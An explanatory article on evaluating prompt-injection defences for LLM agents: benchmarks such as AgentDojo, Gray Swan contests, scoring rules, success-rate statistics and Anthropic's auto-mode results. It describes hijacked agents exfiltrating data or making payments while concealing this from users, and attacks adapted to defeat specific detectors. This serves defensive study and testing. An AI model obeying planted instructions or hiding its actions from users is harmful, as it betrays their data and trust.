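# Evaluating and reporting residual risk for prompt-injection defences

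## Prompt injection, defences against it, and how a test is built

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as though the user or developer had written it. *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes a case in Comet, Perplexity's rival browser with an AI assistant. A user asks Comet to summarise a web page, and the assistant follows instructions that a stranger planted in the page, while it has access to every account the user is logged in to. Perplexity changed the product, and Brave's last check before publication suggested that the fix worked, but later testing showed that it did not fully stop such attacks.

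The mechanism also works when nobody intends harm. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but readable by text-extraction software. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

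Criminals also use prompt injection. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm had found phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

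### Direct and indirect injection, hijacked actions and stolen data

In direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's own message. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in content that the system reads while working for its user, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the indirect form as the harder case for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. In an indirect attack, the user has done nothing wrong and often never sees the text.

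The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the same thing "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives two examples of what a hijacked agent might do, which are downloading and running malicious code and sending out the user's sensitive data. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called data exfiltration. It overlaps with the category of harmful actions, since sending an email is itself an action. However, a wrong payment leaves a trace in the account and a bank can sometimes reverse it, while copying a document leaves the original untouched and the copy can't be recalled.

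Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* illustrates exfiltration with an agent that is supposed to draft replies to meeting requests but, because of one planted email, forwards confidential messages to an outsider. Attackers of ChatGPT most often attempt this kind of theft, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI divides such an attack into a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that reads strangers' text but cannot send data anywhere has a source but no sink for stolen data.

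### Why the model cannot simply ignore the planted text

One remedy would be to treat the web page as data and only the user's words as instructions. Databases use this kind of separation to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the database inserts whatever the visitor typed strictly as a value. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

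David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained prompt injection in terms of how a model runs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page are all in that sequence. A developer can label the untrusted part, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

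He calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model stays confusable and that designers should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He repeats a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools one would give that stranger.

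This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof about all possible ones, so David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. OpenAI also wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Defenders can still try to make attacks rarer and less damaging, but David C adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

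### The kinds of defence

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against prompt injection into four types, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three. Sorting them by the point at which each defence acts gives six types.

Changing the prompt wording takes the least effort of these defences. The developer puts special marks around untrusted text, or repeats the user's request after every tool result so that it stays recent in the model's input. Training changes the model itself. Anthropic, for example, exposes its models to injections in simulated web content and rewards them for refusing to comply.

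Input detectors are separate programs, often small language models, that scan incoming content and flag, delete or rewrite whatever looks like an injection. David C warns against any detector that relies on a list of known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. OpenAI's engineers have a related worry about well-made attacks that resemble scams more than direct commands. Detecting these is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the detector often lacks the context it needs.

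Classifiers on actions check what the agent is about to do rather than how the incoming text looks. ChatGPT has such a check, which tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. With human approval, the agent pauses for a person to approve actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, so the protection depends on how carefully that person reviews them. Enforcement outside the model uses ordinary program code to permit or block actions regardless of the model's output.

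Products combine several of these defences. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists training, monitoring, isolation of running code and user confirmations, among others. Testing the bare model can therefore give quite different results from testing the finished product, so tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* says a test record should describe the complete system, including tool permissions and approval steps.

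### Building a test, with AgentDojo as the example

Most research on these defences has used one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates workplaces in which an agent does routine tasks while an attacker interferes. Nearly every later test has the same parts.

1. The environment is a make-believe world with its own data and tools. AgentDojo has four: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The agent's tool calls really change the data inside.
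2. A user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file. There are 97.
3. An attacker's goal is what the planted text should bring about, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. There are 27, and they range from sending a harmless email to giving away a security code.
4. The planted content states that goal in some wording and sits in a spot that an outsider could realistically control. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, so the testers can choose a spot that the agent will actually read. Otherwise the defence would get credit for attacks that never reached the model.
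5. The scoring rule decides what happened. For every user task and every attacker's goal, a short piece of code inspects the environment and returns yes or no.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. That makes 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues used code for the scoring because a language model acting as judge would also read the planted text, and a good enough injection might hijack the judge along with the agent. But code can be too rigid. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a task that counted as solved only if the recipient's inbox held exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then an unnecessary one failed. In other cases the planted text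 had overwritten the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have succeeded. After such cases were fixed, the share of user tasks that the same undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

### Three measures, and why one is not enough

AgentDojo reports three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Measured with a defence switched on, it shows how much legitimate work the system still completes. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task despite the planted text, with no harmful side effects.

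The attack success rate alone can make a weak model look secure. In the 2024 results, Command R+ had the lowest rate of the ten models tested, 0.95%, against 47.7% for GPT-4o. But it also solved only 25.4% of the user tasks with no attacker present, while GPT-4o solved 69.0%. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked on them.

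The same trap awaits defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues set out the three measures for GPT-4o under several of them, partly from their own runs and partly from published figures:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
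| Input detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The input detector stops most of the attacks but also prevents about half of the useful work, because it halts the agent whenever it flags something and it flags a lot of harmless text. The tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted content, and withholds the rest. CaMeL turns the user's request into fixed program code and restricts where data may flow. The Sanitizer is a second language model that rewrites each tool result to remove the suspicious parts.

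Whether the tool filter appears to raise or lower benign utility depends on the figure used for the undefended model. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 69.0% for undefended GPT-4o, which makes the filter's 73.1% a small gain, and they noted with some surprise that many defences increased benign utility. Compared with the 83.0% in the table, the filter's result is a loss of about ten points. Debenedetti and colleagues also gave two attack success rates for the undefended model, 47.7% in one table and 57.7% in another. The margins of error may also be too narrow. The published percentages fit fractions of 629 and not of 97, so the averages seem to count each user task once for every attacker's goal paired with it. That gives the 69.0% a margin of ±3.6 points, where 97 independent tasks would give about ±9.

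### A baseline from 2024

The tool filter did well partly because of how the test is built. In many AgentDojo cases, the user's task only requires reading, while the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something, so withholding the tools the task doesn't need is enough to stop the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that in 17% of cases the tools for the user's task would also serve the attacker, and the filter offers no protection in those cases. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan after seeing new information, and that the simulated data rarely contains helpful third-party instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. A defence can therefore refuse every change of plan, or discard everything that looks like an instruction, with almost no loss in score. When Li and colleagues wrote 60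 tasks that require replanning and contain helpful instructions, the tool filter and CaMeL lost much of their utility, and utility with two input detectors fell close to zero.

AgentDojo is now a historical baseline. Many defences cut the success rate of its built-in attacks to zero or nearly zero, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose Sanitizer is little more than a well-instructed model, concluded that such benchmarks are "easily saturated". A later version has 949 security cases, so two AgentDojo scores may be based on different numbers of cases. The old runs are still in use. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares a new defence, at 2.0% attack success, with the published logs of four of AgentDojo's built-in defences on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the logs come from live runs,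 while the 2.0% is an estimate from replayed records.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, including ones developed against a particular defence. They warned that a defence which stops any one specific attack is extremely easy to build. Most later evaluations still used the attacks supplied with AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues tested an input detector called PIGuard, which blocked all of the supplied attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. When the attacks were adapted to PIGuard, their success rate on the same agent rose from zero to 28.0%.

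## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers have to decide what to count in its numerator and denominator. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has at least three published rates for a single attempt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded in a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. They then replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on some model in the competition, and 2.5% of those succeeded against Opus 4.5. On an older Gray Swan benchmark the rate was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The 0.5% counts every attempt contestants made, including clumsy ones, while the two higher rates come from attacks that had already succeeded at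 least once.

### What counts as a success

Suppose an agent is drafting replies to emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's confidential messages to an outsider. The agent might repeat the instruction in its reply to the user, or ask the user whether to carry it out. It might call the email tool but have the call blocked by a check. Or it might send the messages. The table shows how three possible scoring rules would treat these runs, assuming that in the last two the agent's reply doesn't mention the forwarding.

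| What the agent does | Rule that searches the reply for the outsider's address | Rule that looks for the tool call | Rule that inspects the outsider's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the instruction, address included | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Asks whether to forward the messages to that address | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Calls the email tool, but a check blocks the call | Failure | Success | Failure |
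| Sends the messages | Failure | Success | Success |

The rule that searches the reply does worst here, because it counts an agent that alerted the user as a successful attack and misses one that quietly sent the messages. AgentDojo's scoring code inspects the simulated environment, as in the last column. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to compare the agent's tool calls or on-screen actions with a target pattern. In their tool-use scenarios, the tools returned prepared or simulated answers, so there was often no real inbox to inspect.

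The blocked call matters most when a product has safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5, gives a success rate of 3.70% for browser attacks on the model alone and zero with auto mode, which adds a scanner for incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If the model falls for an attack but the classifier stops it, the run counts as a failed attack. That is the right score for the product, but it doesn't show how often the model would have done harm if the classifier had missed a dangerous action.

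For some attack goals, the assistant's text output is itself the harm. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which one target was a hiring assistant that scores applicants from 1 to 10. An instruction planted in a résumé succeeds if the assistant gives that applicant at least 8, even if it takes no further action.

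Automated judges make more mistakes with goals like this. Zou and colleagues reviewed some submissions by hand and found several that the automated judges had accepted even though they did not meet the criteria for success. One task required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin for profit, but the judges accepted a sale in which the agent's reply described the price as within the rules. Zou and colleagues later used a stricter judge to choose attacks for a benchmark, so an attack could count as a success in the competition and still not qualify for the benchmark.

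Testers can also choose whether to risk overcounting or undercounting successful attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that a smaller model graded the browser tests. This grader missed almost no successful attacks but might count some failures as successes, so the resulting rate is more likely to be too high than too low. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the grader with a program that checks the result inside the test environment.

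### Hiding the hijack from the user

To succeed in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. They reasoned that users tend to read only that reply, since the log of tool calls is too long to check. If the reply looks normal, the user will probably accept the outcome.

Two judges scored the submissions. The tool judge was the pattern-matching program described above. The prompt judge was a language model that read the reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always concealment. The reply passed only if every score exceeded 7. This judge did not see the planted text, which should make it harder for an injection to hijack the judge too. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 2 used only the prompt judge and 7 used only the tool judge, so a success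 in those 7 is not evidence that the attack was concealed. The threshold of 7 was based on experience with earlier competitions, not tuned on this data, and a different threshold would have changed the published rates.

Requiring the reply to pass the prompt judge lowers the success rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the published rate is 0.5%, and 23.7% of harmful actions came with a passing reply. This suggests that Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, roughly four times its published rate. Gemini's published rate is 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but its rate of harmful actions is about 8 times as high.

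Which figure matters more depends on whether a user who notices the hijack can still undo the harm. Users can't undo data exfiltration, so the 2% is more relevant there. A test that counts an attack as successful only if it is concealed from the user should publish both figures.

### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. They published rates per attempt, which is the more sensible choice, since contestants presumably submitted what looked promising. However, this counts an attack that worked as a failure if nobody submitted it.

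Contest rules can affect the fraction too. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of all valid attempts succeeded in a later contest that included Claude Sonnet 5. Each contestant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. Someone who had learned to break a scenario reliably could therefore add only one success for each model, while all their failed attempts stayed in the denominator.

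Some attempts fail only because the agent never reaches the planted text. In the browser test for Opus 4.5, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered, because different models take different routes through a website. The later version of the test uses only environments where the agent always sees the attack.

A success rate can also count scenarios instead of attempts. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they broke 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. One success is enough to break a scenario, so this share can rise but not fall as attackers keep trying, and it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

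The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken at least once can move in opposite directions. Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, for 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, 36 attempts (0.45%) succeeded, across 8 scenarios. With a scanner for incoming content switched on, 33 attempts (0.41%) succeeded, across 11 scenarios. The change may well be chance, but reporting only the per-attempt rate would show a slight improvement and hide the increase in broken scenarios.

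Anthropic's reports also use different labels over time for what appear to be the same two quantities. The Opus 4.5 report gives Shade's results for "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", while the Opus 5 report gives them for "attempts" and "scenarios". The older 200-attempt figures for coding, such as 10.0% (4 of 40) and 17.5% (7 of 40), all correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 40.

### Success within k attempts

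Attackers rarely have to stop after one try, so some benchmarks report success within k tries, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. The simplest way to predict this from the single-try rate is to assume that tries are independent and each has the same chance p of success. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker with fifty tries has a 39.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

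Two Gray Swan benchmarks allow a comparison with published figures. Zou and colleagues built the older one, Agent Red Teaming (ART), from the 2025 competition. Models at the time violated their rules in 20% to 60% of its scenarios after a single attack attempt, and for most models the figure came close to 100% within ten attempts. The newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data, and were selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic used the benchmark to test Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models.

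| Model | Benchmark | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder because Anthropic showed them only in charts. One chart covered indirect attacks, and another also included direct attacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The Decoder's article does not specify which chart it used. Opus 5 had the lowest rate on the IPI benchmark in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

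Every published figure is lower than the prediction. For Opus 5 the gap is small, and rounding could explain most of it. A rate printed as 0.2% may lie between 0.15% and 0.25%, which gives predictions from 2.2% to 3.7%. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, 0.2% represents only two or three successes, too few for a precise estimate. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Opus 4.5 at 100 tries are far too large for rounding to explain.

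The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed on half of all tries in one scenario and never succeed in nine others. The average single-try rate is 5%, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts 40% success within ten tries. The true average is about 10%, because attacks almost certainly succeed within ten tries in the first scenario and never succeed in the others. Smaller differences also make the formula overestimate success. As p increases, the formula's value rises steeply and then flattens, so its average over unequal scenarios is always lower than its value at their average rate (Jensen's inequality).

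A simple version of this pattern fits the Opus 4.5 results well. If attacks succeeded on 7.5% of tries in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7% for one try, 34.1% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The published figures are 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if attacks succeeded on one try in seven in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the rest, the rates would be 3.1% for one try and 19.3% within fifteen.

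A good fit is not proof, however, because the cause of the shortfall depends on how the testers drew the k tries, which neither Anthropic nor Zou and colleagues explains. The results must be averages of estimated chances rather than counts of broken scenarios, because one broken scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%, more than the 2.0% for Opus 5. If the testers drew different attacks from a fixed stock for each scenario, the shortfall reflects differences between scenarios. But the success rate could then never exceed the share of scenarios for which the stock contains a working attack. ART has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, about 107 each, so a hundred tries might use up nearly all of them, whereas a real attacker could write new ones. If the testers instead repeated one attack k times, differences between strong and weak attacks would produce a shortfall even if the scenarios were equally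 difficult.

The Shade results are better evidence because the number of attempts per scenario is known. In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 (with extended thinking and no safeguards), 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. If every scenario had the same average success rate and attempts were independent, Shade would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios. In coding, the 45 successes against the same model were also clustered, but less strongly. They fell in 13 of 40 scenarios, while the formula predicts 27. Some of the clustering may come from the attacker, since Shade learns from experience and may return to whatever worked before.

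The shortfall is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In the one weak computer-use scenario, the success rate was 7.5% per try, about 14 times the average. At that rate, an attacker making fifteen independent tries would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator whose product resembles this scenario isn't protected by the lower rates in the other thirteen, and couldn't tell from the average that the weak scenario exists.

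Comparisons between models also depend on the number of tries, k. On the IPI benchmark, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly 15 times that of Opus 5 at one try but 10 times at 15 tries. The formula can also underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from failures, because it assumes that the last try is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Whether to report success per attempt or within k attempts depends on the threat. Success within k attempts suits a determined attacker who needs to get through to one target once. The per-attempt rate suits a planted web page that thousands of agents read, because each visit is an attempt against a different user and every success does separate harm. The expected number of victims is the number of visits multiplied by the average success rate per visit, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 0.2%, a thousand visits would produce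 two hijacked agents on average, provided that the page and the agents' tasks are like those in the test.

### A defence that blocks everything

A defence that blocks every tool call has an attack success rate of zero against any attacker, whether harmful actions are counted per attempt, per scenario or within a million tries. It also stops the agent from doing any work that needs a tool, which in AgentDojo is nearly every task.

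Real defences can block harmless work as well as attacks, as the input detector in AgentDojo did. Benign utility is one measure of this problem. Another is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs or actions that a defence flags or blocks. The two can differ because a false alarm may end the task or may only delay it briefly while the user approves the action.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. On average, it will raise about ten false alarms and catch 0.9 attacks per thousand tasks. A user who has to approve each flagged action will find that more than 90% of them are harmless, and may stop reading them carefully.

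This is why the zero for Opus 5 with auto mode is hard to interpret. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, but Anthropic doesn't report alongside this result how many harmless browser tasks the model completed with auto mode on. Auto mode may reduce that number only slightly, but the published result doesn't show whether it does.

Anthropic reports both refusals of malicious requests and success on permitted ones for a related risk, in which the malicious request to a coding agent comes from the user. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, up from 76.60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on harmless and dual-use requests (sensitive ones that Anthropic's rules permit) fell from 97.33% to 91.55%. Judged on refusals alone, Sonnet 5 would look better than Opus 5, which refused slightly fewer malicious requests (89.00%)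 but succeeded on 99.82% of the permitted ones.

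## What zero successful attacks shows

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for individual and team plans. In auto mode, a content scanner and an action classifier replace user approval for most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with several tests, including a study of human approval and a pilot with the safety firm Apollo Research. For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, whose 720 attack attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode all failed.

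### The evaluation

Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times. The scenarios were withheld from Anthropic, so its engineers could not tune auto mode to them. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data exfiltration, financial fraud or credential phishing. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they are weaker evidence than attacks developed against auto mode itself.

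The firm also ran the scenarios on the Claude models with the safeguards off, and on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Setting | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Anthropic's "latest models" | No added safeguards | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
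| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic gave only percentages for the last three rows. The counts in those rows are the whole numbers that match the percentages, assuming the "latest models" are the same three models.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly did the researchers look for it, and how many patients did they study, for how long? The results for GPT-5.6 Sol help answer the first question. If no attack had worked on any system, the attacks might have been ineffective or the scoring might have been faulty. The 137 successes make both explanations unlikely.

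The results for Claude without safeguards are a bigger problem for Anthropic's claim about auto mode. These models resisted nearly every attack unaided, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect, the two successful attacks would both fall in the runs without safeguards a quarter of the time. Anthropic's own browser test of Opus 5 is better evidence of what the safeguards add. In that test, the attack success rate fell from 3.70% to zero with auto mode on.

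Trajectory Labs built one simple browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore described the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a deployment might have. It also noted that the test covered the versions available on 17 July, and that OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review that could change OpenAI's result. Anthropic wrote that auto mode relies on classification and "therefore does not eliminate risk", and it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

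Other Anthropic pages give similar cautions. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, and the documentation page *Choose a permission mode* warns that it "does not guarantee safety".

The August post said that no attack succeeded "against any of our models", but the reported test covered three models. According to the documentation, auto mode also runs with older models, including Opus 4.7. The attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7, but the post gives no result for it.

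Some of Anthropic's staff made stronger claims. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same title, Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu as saying a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop one kind of attack, which uses a malicious software package.

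### The rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told them that a complication absent from a series can still happen, and that a simple formula from the statistician Hanley gives an upper limit on how common it can plausibly be.

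As in the calculation of success within k attempts, n independent attempts that each succeed with chance p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it works well for n above 30.

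If none of 720 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/720, which is 0.42%, or one in 240. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

Drug regulators expect companies to use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Researchers can also use it in advance to decide how large a study should be. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. To support a bound of 0.1% on the attack success rate, a security tester would need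 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

However, the 720 attempts are not independent. They are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and an attack that fails once in a scenario will probably fail there again. Counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the term to repeated answers to the same question.

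The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends for safety tests:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario, the auto mode result works out as follows:

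| Agreement between repeats (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.2% |

The rows in between are rough because the design effect is only an approximation in this calculation. The last row's bound, about 4.2% (4.1% without the rule's rounding), is firmer because it allows for the pattern that is hardest to detect, where the attack always succeeds in some scenarios and never in the others. A bound that allows for this pattern also holds for every other pattern. For example, suppose the average success rate is 5% because the attack always succeeds in one scenario in twenty and never in the rest. A randomly chosen scenario then has a 5% chance of revealing the weakness, however often the testers repeat it. If the average is 5% because the attack succeeds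 on one run in five in a quarter of scenarios, ten runs of a randomly chosen scenario would reveal the weakness about 22% of the time.

Repeated attempts at the same attack can give different results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that graders judged harmful. One of those four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses. In the auto mode evaluation, the two successes against unguarded Claude also suggest that the all-or-nothing assumption is too pessimistic, since an attack that always worked would have succeeded in all ten attempts, but two successes are weak evidence. The 42 and 137 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative if Anthropic had published them by scenario.

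Zero successful attacks doesn't establish how much risk remains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that adjusts for groups of related questions. His formula uses the differences between individual scores and the average score, so when all 720 scores are zero, it gives a margin of error of exactly zero, with or without the adjustment. This would mean that the test had established immunity with perfect precision. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a related weakness. Of the methods it compared in simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian one that accounted for the grouping produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

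Running the scenarios on three models doesn't help much either. All three faced the same 72 scenarios, so the extra runs add no new situations, and an average over the models could hide a weakness in one. Adding the runs together and dividing 3 by 2,160 gives 0.14%, but this calculation doesn't account for either problem.

The 72 scenarios may amount to fewer than 72 independent tests, because test writers often produce many cases from a few templates, and cases from one template tend to succeed or fail together. If the scenarios came from only twelve attack families, and each family worked or failed as a whole, the upper bound would be 22%. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of families. The bound is also looser for any one kind of work. If half the scenarios involved a browser, the upper bound for browsing would be about 8%, based on 36 scenarios.

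### A targeted attack in the same month

These bounds apply only to attacks drawn the same way as those Trajectory Labs tried. On 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack that got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute his code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% for three variants, each run five times, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes.

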